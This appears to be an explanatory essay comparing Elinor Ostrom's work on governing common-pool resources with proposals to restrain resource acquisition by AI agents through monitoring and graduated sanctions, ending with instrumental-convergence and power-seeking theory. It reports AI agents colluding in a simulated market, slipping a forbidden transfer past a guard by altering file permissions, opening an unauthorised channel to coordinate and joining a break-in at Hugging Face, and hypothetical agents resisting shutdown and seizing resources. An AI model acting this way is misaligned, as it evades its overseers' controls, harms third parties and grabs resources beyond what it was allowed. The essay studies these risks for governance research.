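# Differences between common-pool resource dilemmas and resource acquisition by advanced AI agents

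## Commons dilemmas and the conditions under which users solve them

In a commons dilemma, several people draw on one resource and each gains by taking more, though all would be better off if all took less. Overfishing is the standard example. For decades, most economists who wrote about such dilemmas assumed that users could not solve the problem themselves, and that either a government had to regulate the resource or somebody had to divide it into private holdings. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University, collected cases in which herders, irrigators and fishers had solved it themselves, some of them centuries ago. They practised self-governance, meaning that they made and enforced their own rules for the shared resource, and they usually punished a first offence lightly and repeated offences more harshly. Ostrom shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

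Some researchers now propose a similar arrangement for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by acting through tools, accounts or other software. An agent that runs an online shop, for example, may write to suppliers, pay invoices and rent servers. Resource acquisition means gaining compute (the processing power of computer chips), money, influence or other means that help an agent reach its goals. Some agents in a large population may take far too much. The commons template is the proposal that the other agents restrain them by monitoring and graduated sanctions, as villagers restrain a neighbour who overgrazes the common pasture. How well the template fits depends on the details of the villagers' situation.

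### Four kinds of goods

The villagers shared a common-pool resource. Keeping people away from such a resource is costly, and whatever one user takes is gone for the others. McKean, a political scientist who has studied village commons in Japan, sorts goods into four kinds according to whether they have each of these two properties.

| | Keeping people out is easy | Keeping people out is costly |
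|---|---|---|
| One person's use leaves less for others | Private goods: a sheep, a fish, a cake | Common-pool resources: a pasture, a fishery, a forest |
| One person's use leaves as much for others | Club goods: the company of fellow members | Public goods: national defence, the beam of a lighthouse |

People are tempted to let others provide public goods, but nobody can use those goods up. Users of a common-pool resource may neglect its upkeep in the same way, and they may also exhaust it.

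In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) distinguishes the resource system from the resource units. The system is the stock that people share, such as a fishing ground or an irrigation canal. The units are the flow they take from it, such as tons of fish or cubic metres of water. Many boats can work one fishing ground, but a fish caught by one boat is no longer available to the others. A renewable resource lasts if users take units, on average, no faster than the system replaces them. Ostrom applies the distinction to artificial resources too, including bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers, whose users consume processing time. *Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) adds corporate and government treasuries and the Internet.

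The term "common-pool resource", which is easily confused with "common property", describes physical facts about a resource, as McKean points out. Common property is an arrangement in which a definite group holds rights to a resource and excludes others. If nobody holds such rights, the resource is under open access and is likely to be depleted rapidly once demand is high enough. A fishery can change from open access to common property and still be a common-pool resource.

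### The pool game

Economists usually write the dilemma as a game. Each of n users has an endowment e, which might be hours of work, and puts a part xᵢ of it into the pool. Whatever the user holds back earns a fixed return w per unit, like a wage. The pool yields F(X) in total, where X is the sum of what all the users put in, and each user receives a share of that yield in proportion to xᵢ. User i therefore earns

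w(e − xᵢ) + (xᵢ/X)F(X), where F(X) = aX − bX².

The term −bX² represents crowding. Each unit of effort in the pool earns a − bX, so every added unit, whoever adds it, lowers the return on all the others.

Suppose there are eight users, with w = 5, a = 23 and b = 0.25. Compared with leaving the pool alone, the group gains a surplus of (a − w)X − bX², which is 18X − 0.25X². The surplus reaches its maximum of 324 when 18 = 0.5X, or X = 36. Each user then has 4.5 units in the pool, and each unit earns 14 there, compared with 5 outside.

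A user who considers only their own earnings will not stop at 4.5, because adding one more unit gains them about 7.6, while the other seven users together lose about 7.9. Users keep adding units until no one can gain by a further change, which is the equilibrium of the game. For each user that point satisfies 18 − 0.25X − 0.25xᵢ = 0, and since the eight are identical, X = 8xᵢ, which gives xᵢ = 8 and X = 64. The surplus is then 18 × 64 − 0.25 × 64² = 128, or about 39.5 per cent of the maximum. With n users the equilibrium preserves a fraction 4n/(n + 1)² of the maximum surplus, so two users keep 89 per cent of it and a hundred keep less than 4 per cent.

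An agreement to put in 4.5 units each would solve the problem if all eight users kept it. But if seven keep it, the eighth does best by putting in about 20 units, which raises that user's surplus from 40.5 to about 102. A user with an endowment of only 10 units could raise it only to about 76. The temptation to cheat therefore grows with a user's endowment, at least up to a point.

The game assumes that users are alike, have full information, never talk and cannot change the rules. Ostrom described why theorists thought the last assumption was harmless. Rules are a public good for the group, because every member benefits from them whether or not that member helped write them. Catching and punishing violators is also a public good. The theorists therefore reasoned that people who cannot restrain their own grazing would be unlikely to volunteer to write or enforce rules.

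### Talk and fines in the laboratory

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) reports laboratory experiments with this game that tested whether players could keep agreements that no outsider enforced. The experiments compared talk alone, fines alone, and talk followed by fines. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) gives the set-up and the results. Eight people played for real money, usually 15 to 25 dollars for a session of an hour to an hour and a half. In every round, each player had either 10 or 25 tokens to divide between the pool and a safe investment. The group did best when it put a total of 36 tokens in the pool, and the equilibrium was 64, as in the worked example. Players made their decisions in private.

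| What the players could do | Tokens per player | Surplus, as % of the best possible | Surplus after the cost of fining, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 10 | 34 | |
| Neither talk nor fine | 25 | 21 | |
| Talk once | 25 | 55 | |
| Talk before every round | 10 | 99 | |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 73 | |
| Fine one another, without talk | 25 | 37 | 9 |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 25 | 85 | 67 |
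| Talk, then vote to adopt fines | 25 | 93 | 90 |

Players who could not talk did about as badly as the theory predicts, or worse. Talking improved their results a great deal, although game theorists had assumed that unenforceable promises would have no effect. Even groups that first had to pay for the chance to talk reached about 80 per cent, against 34 without it. Players used the time to work out the best total and divide it up. If they met again and saw that the total had been exceeded, they scolded the unknown offender. Working out the best total seems to have mattered less than the rest of the discussion. In a related experiment by Robert Moir, the experimenter told the players which joint strategy would pay best, and their behaviour changed for only one round.

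Communication helped less when players had larger endowments. Players who talked before every round came very close to the optimum with 10 tokens each. With 25 tokens, they reached only 73 per cent of it and broke their agreements 13 per cent of the time. Ostrom compares the smaller endowment to farmers sharing a forest with handsaws, and the larger one to farmers sharing it with chain saws.

Fines worked very badly when players could not talk to each other. A player could pay a fee to fine another, identified only by a computer number. Players imposed far more fines than theory predicts, mostly on heavy investors, though some apparently fined those they suspected of having fined them. Overuse fell, but the fees and fines exceeded the gain, leaving groups with 9 per cent of the possible surplus, less than half of what they got without fines. Fines worked well after a single conversation.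 Groups that talked and then voted to adopt fines did best, breaking their agreements only 4 per cent of the time.

Some of that last advantage may come from selection, since a group that votes for fines is probably already cooperative. The sanctioning experiments also gave every player a free, exact report of what each of the others had invested. Among fishers and herders, someone has to take the time to check, and the theory expects people to leave such work to others.

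### Eight design principles

For the field, Ostrom compared commons that had lasted a very long time: alpine meadows in Switzerland, village forests in Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. Their particular rules differed so much that no rule could explain why they had lasted. Water went with the land in one Spanish district and to the highest bidder at a Sunday auction in another. She therefore looked for more general features, and found seven that all the cases shared and an eighth that the larger ones had as well. These are the design principles:

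1. Clear boundaries: users know who may take units and where the resource ends.
2. Rules that fit: limits on taking suit local conditions and match what users must contribute in labour, materials or money.
3. Collective choice: most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitoring: those who check the resource and the users' behaviour are users themselves or answer to the users.
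5. Graduated sanctions: penalties depend on how serious an offence is and on its circumstances.
6. Conflict resolution: users and their officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. Freedom to organise: outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own institutions.
8. Nested enterprises: in larger systems, several layers of organisation divide the work of governing.

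Ostrom called the list speculative and did not claim that a commons must satisfy every item to survive. It has held up fairly well. In *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas (2009) reviewed 112 studies and counted a case in favour of a principle if a commons with it had succeeded or a commons without it had failed. Monitoring of users had 54 cases for it and 10 against, and graduated sanctions had 40 for and 8 against. Nested enterprises had the weakest support, with 34 for and 16 against. The count is rough because it relies on each researcher's own measure of success.

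Wai Fung Lam directly compared self-governance with government control by studying 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some run by farmers and others by a state agency. Ostrom reports that, after Lam accounted for differences in terrain and size, the farmers' systems were in better repair, supplied more water and produced more crops, even though many had dams of mud, trees and stones while the agency's systems had modern engineering.

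The commons template borrows the fourth and fifth principles, which are also the most puzzling, because monitors spend time and effort for everyone's benefit and the first penalties are surprisingly small. Ostrom explained them with an idea from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who had studied why people pay taxes. Most taxpayers pay without direct force, as long as they believe that others pay too and that the state catches those who do not. Levi calls this quasi-voluntary compliance. Similarly, a herder in a village commons is willing to keep the rules but unwilling to be the only one who does. By monitoring the neighbours, the herder learns how many of them are keeping the rules. That information is useful to the herder, so monitoring is not purely work for the public good.

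Monitoring often takes little effort. When farmers take turns using irrigation water, the next farmer waits at the canal for the current one to finish, and each deters the other from cheating. Communities that appointed guards gave them a reason to be diligent. In the Spanish irrigation districts, for example, guards kept part of the fines.

A small first fine makes sense if most offenders are ordinary users in temporary hardship. It stops the offence and shows the offender that cheats get caught, without causing the resentment that a heavy fine would. Users who keep breaking the rules face rising penalties, up to banishment. Villagers could also judge when not to enforce the rules. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everybody in the Japanese village of Yamanaka was stealing wood from the common forest, and almost everybody knew it. The inspectors kept quiet because they understood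 the thieves' desperation and expected it to pass. The thieves took no more than they needed, and the forest survived.

Light penalties worked in such villages, where people already had strong reasons to stay on good terms and an offender stood to lose much more than the fine. The populations Ostrom studied were stable. People farmed the same plots year after year and expected their grandchildren to inherit them, so a reputation for reliability was valuable in all their dealings. Members of each community also did not differ greatly in wealth, skill, knowledge or ethnicity.

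### The fishery at Alanya

A more recent case, which Ostrom took from Fikret Berkes's research, shows most clearly how far a good rule can reduce the need for policing. In Alanya, Turkey, about a hundred fishers worked close to shore, many in boats with crews of two or three. In the early 1970s they competed for the best spots, sometimes violently, which raised everyone's costs. The local cooperative, to which half of them belonged, began experimenting with ways to share the spots and arrived at a system that worked after more than ten years of trial and error.

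Every September the fishers listed all licence holders, including those outside the cooperative, and all usable fishing sites. They had spaced the sites so that nets at one would not block the fish from reaching the next. Each fisher drew a starting site by lot. From September to January everyone moved one site east each day, and from January to May one site west. Because the fish migrate along the coast, the change of direction gave every boat an equal chance at them.

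A fisher with a poor site for the day might be tempted to use a good one, but the fisher whose turn it was would be there early, ready to defend it by force if necessary. The others would support the rightful holder because their own good days depended on the same rule. The people a violation hurt were therefore the ones who noticed it, and they did so without special effort. At the coffeehouse, the fishers settled the few violations that did occur.

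The rotation at Alanya worked with very little need for sanctions because a boat can be in only one place at a time and the neighbours can see where it is. The fishers also had some official backing. National legislation gave cooperatives a say over local arrangements, and each year the mayor and the local gendarmes received a copy of the signed agreement.

### Where the findings apply

Ostrom was cautious about generalising from such cases. She compared herself to a biologist who studies a simple organism because it shows a certain process clearly, without assuming that all organisms are like it. She allowed that her cases might exaggerate the tendency to self-organise. Each resource lay within a single country and had between 50 and 15,000 users, who depended on it heavily for their income. She chose heavily dependent users so that, if a group failed to organise, the reason could not be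 that the benefits were unimportant to its members.

The resources Ostrom studied were renewable and scarce enough for overuse to matter. Their users could seriously harm one another but not outsiders. This excludes one-sided pollution, where a factory pollutes a river and the people downstream cannot pollute the factory's water in return, and any group that could form a cartel and control enough of a market to move the price. The remaining cases are still a large part of the world's commons. By one estimate that Ostrom cites, small inshore fisheries employ 90 per cent of all fishermen. She hoped her findings would also be useful in a somewhat wider range of settings, but offered this as a presumption for others to test.

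Ten years later Ostrom listed the conditions under which, by broad agreement among field researchers, users are more likely to organise. Four concern the resource:

- It is worth saving, neither too far gone nor so plentiful that restraint brings no advantage.
- Users can get reliable signs of its condition often and cheaply.
- Its flow of units is fairly predictable.
- It is small enough, given the available transport and communications, for users to know its boundaries and its internal variety.

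The other six concern the users:

- They depend on the resource for a major part of their livelihood.
- They share a picture of how it works and of how their actions affect it and one another.
- They give enough weight to its future benefits.
- They trust one another to keep promises, and return good treatment with good treatment.
- They can set rules for access and harvesting without higher authorities overruling them.
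- They have some experience of organising and leading, from other local associations or from the example of neighbours.

None of these conditions is strictly required. Each affects whether users expect new rules to leave them better off, and a group that lacks several of them may still organise if the expected benefit is large enough. The government also influences whether users organise, since it can provide information and courts or insist on making every decision itself.

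By 2002 Ostrom had added a seventh condition for the users, that uncoordinated use harms those with more wealth and political influence in much the same way as it harms everyone else. If it does, they may well contribute a large share of what organising requires. If they have less at stake in the resource, they may refuse to contribute, or may obstruct rules that would force them to cut back.

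## The case that AI agents share commons and can govern them

Companies and individuals now run teams of AI agents that draw on the same accounts, files and machines. Researchers who favour the commons template think these agents are in the same situation as the villagers. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues make this case most directly in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*. They presented the paper in July 2026 at *Trustworthy AI for Good*, a workshop that several of them helped to organise at the machine-learning conference ICML in Seoul.

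### Artificial commons

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that agents running on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, often succeed only if they cooperate and share tools, finite resources and the authority to make decisions. They call these shared things artificial commons, and give open-source codebases, public databases and compute as examples. Agents that share them can repeat the familiar failures of human groups by leaving the work to others, taking too much or getting in one another's way. Efforts to stop them can also go wrong, because enforcement uses up resources and one punishment may provoke another.

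Developers currently align a model, or make it behave as people intend, mostly by training it to respond well to a human user. That training does not settle how a group of models will share a resource. Twenty agents might each prudently reserve a few spare machines in case a job overruns, and together leave none for anyone else. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore want researchers to test a model together with the institution it works in, and to vary the resource, the mix of agents, the method of enforcement and the ways an offender can make amends. They argue that sanctions must be understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, and that more punishment alone is not enough.

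Ostrom had already extended the idea of a commons to mainframe computers and to the treasuries of firms and governments, whose resource units are budget allocations. She also distinguished several kinds of damage from overuse. Users of a renewable resource may crowd one another temporarily or take so much that they destroy the stock. Users of a nonrenewable resource such as oil may race to withdraw it, which raises costs and reduces the total they can recover. Overuse of a computer cluster causes only crowding, because new processing time becomes available every hour. A fixed annual budget is more like an oil field, because money that one agent spends in January is no longer available in December. A single firm's cluster or budget fits Ostrom's description of a commons well, but it is less clear that compute and money in the wider economy do.

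Peer review is another example. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that each manuscript uses up reviewers' effort, while agents can now write papers much faster than anyone can reliably check them. Törnberg proposes making publication depend on reviewing. An agent's operator would earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them on submissions, and papers that take more work to evaluate would require more credits. This resembles the irrigation systems in which a farmer's share of water depended on the labour they contributed. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues for a still wider use of Ostrom's findings, treating all eight design principles as "alignment operators" that bring each agent's interests closer to those of the group.

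### Penalties that do not depend on an agent's goals

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how penalties could restrain agents. It starts with a group that would do best if everyone followed a certain pattern of behaviour, but where a member could gain Δu by departing from it. An institution can deduct a sanction S from any member that departs, leaving a net gain of Δu − S. If S is larger than the biggest gain open to any member, no member profits by departing alone, and the pattern becomes an equilibrium.

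This assumes that the institution catches every violation. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by the same group, allows for imperfect detection. If a violation leads to a sanction S with probability p, the sanction is large enough when pS is at least as large as the gain from the violation. In the pool game with eight users, the one who broke the agreement gained about 62. If every violation were punished, a penalty of just over 62 would remove the temptation, but if monitors catch only one violation in four, the penalty has to be about 248.

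The institution is a governance graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a status, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, that determines what an agent may do. Each arrow is a permitted change of status, with the evidence that triggers it and any penalty it imposes. A public manifest lists all of this in advance. One program, the Oracle, compares the agents' observable actions with the manifest. Another, the Controller, applies the penalties and records them in a log that no one can alter. Some arrows let a fined agent regain full standing through good conduct.

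Each rule explicitly follows a grammar that Ostrom devised with Sue Crawford, which specifies whom the rule binds, what they must or must not do, under what conditions, and the penalty for violating it. Without a penalty, the statement is a norm rather than a rule. Pierucci and colleagues regard the written instructions that developers give a model as norms, which a capable agent may ignore when they conflict with its goal. People often follow norms because of moral commitment or concern for their reputation. AI systems may have no reliable equivalent of these motives, so the governance graph relies on penalties alone. Its designers see this as a strength, since an agent can have any goal as long as it does not benefit from breaking the rules.

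They also expect the method to suit large populations. A group of a hundred agents has 4,950 pairs, any of which might interact badly. Designers would need to check a governance graph only once, and the institution would then track each of the hundred agents' standing.

### The test with colluding firms

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the governance graph in a simulated Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to sell and the price falls as total sales rise. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold the same two products over many rounds and could not talk to each other. Lin and colleagues had found in 2024 that agents in this market tend to divide it, each taking over one product, which keeps prices high for buyers.

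The experiment compared firms under no rules, firms whose instructions contained a written ban on collusion, and firms under a governance graph. It used three language models, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs for each condition. Under the governance graph, the Oracle applied fixed statistical thresholds to sales and market shares. A firm that crossed them received a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and 100 per cent of a round's profit, and at worst a temporary ban from the market. The collusion score in the table runs from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

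| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The governance graph reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban made little difference overall, and the pair of GPT-5 Mini models colluded more with it. Announcing the penalties was not enough to make the firms comply, since the institution had to act in 81 of the 90 runs. It mostly used the milder sanctions, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions.

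These results are good evidence that rising penalties can change how language models behave, but weaker evidence about commons. Mathematically, the Cournot game closely resembles the pool game, because each added unit of sales lowers the price for both firms, just as each added unit of effort lowers the return for every fisher. But holding back, which preserves a fishery, amounts to a cartel among sellers, so the institution was punishing restraint. A cartel member can usually earn more in the short run by selling more, so the fines pushed the firms toward something they already had some reason to do, whereas fines in a fishery have to work against the temptation to take more. The firms also had no part in making the rules or watching each other. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect the same graph to work for shared resources if the detectors are changed, but they did not test this. They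 also warn that firms might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds.

### Agents that write their own laws

An experiment with a simulated fishery comes much closer to self-governance. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) extends GovSim, an earlier simulation, so that the agents can make laws. In the new version, GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents share a lake for up to twelve rounds. The fish left after each harvest double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Every agent needs seven fish per round, and an agent that falls short and has no savings left drops out for good.

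After each harvest, the agents hold a discussion and may propose laws, which they write as short computer programs. Software tests each proposal and shows the voters its immediate effects. If a majority approves, the simulation applies the law from that round on. Laws can limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or expel a member.

Rehm compared communities that could make laws with communities that could only talk, in three versions of the lake. Eight language models each played five runs of every version, giving 40 runs per condition. A run counted as a success if the community lasted all twelve rounds and no one starved, even if members had voted to expel someone.

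| Version of the lake | Sustainable catch per round (five agents need 35) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | falls to 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

When resources were abundant, giving agents the power to make laws raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points. The evidence for this gain is moderate. Rehm paired runs that had the same model and starting conditions. In twelve pairs only the run with laws succeeded, and in three only the run without them did. A split that uneven would arise by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time, but 21 per cent after correcting for the study's six comparisons. Five of the eight models did better with laws.

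The advantage disappeared under fatal scarcity, where the lake could not feed five agents however carefully they fished. Supporters of the template can fairly answer that this was no longer a commons dilemma, since restraint alone could not save everyone. Ostrom also expected users to organise only around a resource that had not deteriorated too far. This defence is weaker for the duress condition, where the early rounds supplied exactly enough extra fish to cover the later shortage, so a community that saved from the start could have kept all its members. Communities with laws lasted about a round longer on average but succeeded no more often.

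The agents' votes explain much of the failure. Across the three versions, they often proposed expelling a named member but passed only 1.6 per cent of these proposals, compared with 35.4 per cent of those for catch limits. When Rehm gave communities facing fatal scarcity a common treasury of 100 units, the agents passed the laws needed to distribute it. Success rose from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, and nearly all the successful communities kept all five members.

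Another test by Rehm is relevant to graduated sanctions, which end in banishment. It took a law from one of the runs and varied when its expulsion clause would take effect. Agents approved the law 8 per cent of the time when the preview named a member who would leave at once, and 55 per cent of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later round. Graduated sanctions resemble the second case, because members agree to them before anyone faces the final penalty. Agents might therefore accept such sanctions early on, even though they would refuse to expel a particular neighbour. In Rehm's law, however, a crisis triggered the expulsion, whether or not anyone had committed an offence.

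### What this would mean for an agent that keeps expanding

Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gain resources. Pierucci and colleagues repeat the standard example of an agent that wants only to calculate digits of π but would still benefit from unlimited computers. If the commons template works, such an agent also has a reason to hold back. Suppose it starts to occupy most of a shared cluster. Other agents' jobs slow down, so they have a reason to find out why, and the more it takes, the easier it is to identify. It receives a warning, then fines, and then a suspension from the cluster. An agent that foresees this will keep to its share, whatever it wants the computers for.

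Having several monitors helps to make the threat of a penalty credible. If seven neighbours each have an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing a violation, at least one of them will notice 79 per cent of the time. A penalty of about 78 would then deter the cheat in the pool game, whereas with a single neighbour it would have to be 310. Independence is a strong assumption for AI agents, however, because, as Törnberg notes, agents that seem separate may run on the same model and make the same mistakes. Seven agents that all miss the same violations are little better than a single monitor.

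Experiments in which agents punish one another have given mixed results. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) simulated a commons whose members could inspect their peers, give up some of their own payoff to punish those who took too much, and vote on a shared norm. They report that punishment and learning from successful peers can produce cooperation in several language models, though some cooperate much more readily than others. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that a fixed cap on a dominant agent's harvest kept some models from depleting the pool, which they otherwise emptied within a few rounds.

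Other studies found that agents punish each other badly or avoid doing so. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which four players could contribute to a common fund and then pay to fine one another. Such fines raise contributions among people, but they brought no gain among language models, because the models punished generosity by fining the most conspicuous contributor instead of those who gave little. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents designed rules for their own societies in 30 separate runs and never proposed that members should pay to punish each other. In about half the runs, they proposed penalties that an overseer or the simulation itself would apply.

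One explanation is that punishment is a public good, as Ostrom's predecessors argued. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), an earlier study by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and others, let agents pay one token to take three from another player, and notes that each agent would prefer that someone else pay. Penalties applied automatically by a program avoid this problem. On present evidence, the template works better when software enforces the rules than when the agents do.

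### Closed pools and automatic penalties

Sceptics can object that the experiments assume the conditions in dispute. Rehm's agents can fish in only one lake, and the simulation carries out every law they pass. The firms in the Cournot market cannot hide their sales, refuse a fine or trade elsewhere. Outside a simulation, an agent might rent servers from another supplier or use an account that its peers cannot see, and a powerful agent might resist a penalty.

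Supporters have a good reply where someone controls the agents' surroundings. An agent normally spends money, sends messages and starts programs through software its operator has installed, so the operator can limit a shared budget, log every withdrawal and block an account automatically. Supporters recommend building such conditions into real systems. The fishers at Alanya also had to create the boundaries of their commons, by listing the licence holders and marking out the sites.

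Penalties can be useful even when they do not deter. Some agents keep no memory between sessions, so they cannot learn from a fine. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes rules for knowledge bases that many agents edit, uses graduated sanctions to contain such agents. Slowing an agent's access limits the damage it can do and alerts its operator to a problem. Törnberg concedes that sanctions and reputation become less effective when someone can copy or replace an agent, and would hold the people or organisations that operate it accountable.

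Automatic enforcement still needs records that agents cannot manipulate. In experiments reported in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), agents sometimes got a forbidden transfer past a guard program by first changing the file's visible permissions. A guard that checked the original permissions stopped this.

The reply thus makes the template more practical, but it moves enforcement from the agents to their operators. It also depends on the operators being able to keep agents inside the system. Törnberg describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was running in cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they discovered an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face,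 a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain information about the evaluation. Agents can evidently organise in large numbers without human help, as self-governance requires, but these agents used that ability to escape the rules.

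## The case that resource acquisition is a different problem

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for information about their evaluation, and another company's computers were a means of getting it. According to an argument older than today's language models, almost every capable agent has reason to gather resources as a means to its goal, whatever that goal is. If so, an agent that keeps acquiring compute and money may have little in common with a herder who puts too many sheep on the pasture.

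### From a chess robot to power-seeking

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm, because any sufficiently advanced system will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that appear unless designers deliberately counteract them. The example in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play once someone switches it off, so it will try to prevent that. More space, time, energy and matter would help it pursue chess, so it will try to acquire them, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts.

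Omohundro considers an agent that assigns every outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Advanced systems should come to resemble such an agent because inconsistent preferences waste resources. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up time and fuel without ending up anywhere better. A system that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove such inconsistencies.

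In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea in the form that later writers discuss, known as the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue survival, stable goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources, because these would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. He also held that intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so a very intelligent agent need not care about people.

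Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, restates the argument without utility functions. The argument applies to systems that plan how to reach their objectives, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or persuasion. Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. Money, compute, infrastructure, skilled labour and social influence all provide options. If such a system pursues an objective its designers did not intend, having more options will usually help it.

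In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, OpenAI rewarded one team of AI players only for staying hidden and the other only for finding them. Both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps in the arena. The hiders had no obvious use for the ramps, but they locked them away so the seekers couldn't use them to get past the hiders' defences. A resource may thus be worth taking just to keep it from a rival, whereas in the pool game nobody gains from a neighbour's loss.

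80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* lists as a common objection that people do not seem to seek power at every opportunity. Carlsmith replies that power-seeking depends on circumstances as well as goals. Most people have abilities close to those of their peers, face laws and social pressure, and care about right and wrong. Few devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, because the returns on the effort are too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Training might produce planners that never consider seizing power, though he expects this to be delicate.

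### A model of when an agent takes resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) expressed Omohundro's argument as a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there. An action can change the region's state and can use up, return or produce resources. Resources need not be physical. For example, a technology is a resource if having it makes more actions possible.

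The agent cares only about how the regions end up. Its utility is a sum,

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent considers every sequence of actions that its resources allow and carries out the one with the highest total. Extra resources never rule out a plan, because the agent can leave them unused. They therefore do no harm, and they are valuable whenever the best plan needs them.

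An agent is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ is the same in every state. Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to know whether such an agent would leave the region alone, as some people hope a powerful AI would leave humans alone. Their central concept is the cheap lunch, a plan for one region that gives back everything it uses and yields something extra. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually repay the energy that went into making them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems:

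- If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that some optimal plan leaves free, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region.
- Let u be the best result the agent can achieve elsewhere without taking anything from the region. If a cheap lunch pays for a plan that achieves more than u elsewhere, every optimal plan takes resources from the region.
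- Suppose the agent does care about the region, and the gap between the best and worst states there is worth Δ to it. If a cheap lunch pays for a plan that achieves more than u + Δ elsewhere, every optimal plan still takes resources from the region.

They illustrate the theorems with a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which every region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it may value them more in some regions than in others.

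Suppose a workshop contains eight 0s and a village contains eight 1s. The agent values each 1 in the workshop at 1 and each 1 in the village at w. If it leaves the village alone, it has to burn four of the workshop's bits to flip the other four, for a total value of 4 + 8w. If it burns the whole village, it can flip all eight bits in the workshop, for a total value of 8.

| Value of each village bit, w | Utility if it spares the village | Utility if it burns the village | What the agent does |
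|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | Burns it |
| 0.25 | 6 | 8 | Burns it |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8 | Either |
| 0.75 | 10 | 8 | Spares it |

Burning is better for the agent when 8 is greater than 4 + 8w, which is the condition in the third theorem with u = 4 and Δ = 8w. So an agent can care somewhat about the village and still destroy it. An agent that cares more may still change the village in ways its inhabitants dislike. If they preferred a mixture of 0s and 1s, an agent with any positive w would burn or flip all their 0s except perhaps one.

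Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful agent will trade with the inhabitants of a region only while trade brings it more than taking their resources would. It will leave them alone only if it values the region in its present state or if taking the resources would use up more than it would gain. Richer supplies elsewhere would not protect the inhabitants, because the agent can exploit both the asteroid belt and the Earth. Every square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it hold about ten times as much energy.

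Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, applies a similar comparison to weaker systems. An AI that might lose a conflict has less reason to start one, so its choice depends on how much it expects to gain from cooperating and from fighting. Suppose trade would bring an agent 20, a successful seizure 100 and a failed one a loss of 50. If seizure succeeds with probability p, it has an expected value of 100p − 50(1 − p), which exceeds the 20 from trade only if p is above about 47 per cent.

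The agent is the only decision-maker in the theorems. The model represents inhabitants and rivals only in how a region responds to the agent's actions, and in the model the agent can predict those responses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this limit and suggest further work on competition among similarly powerful agents. The theorems therefore do not prove their conclusions about trade, although those conclusions are a reasonable interpretation of the model.

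### Why an agent might not hold back as a herder does

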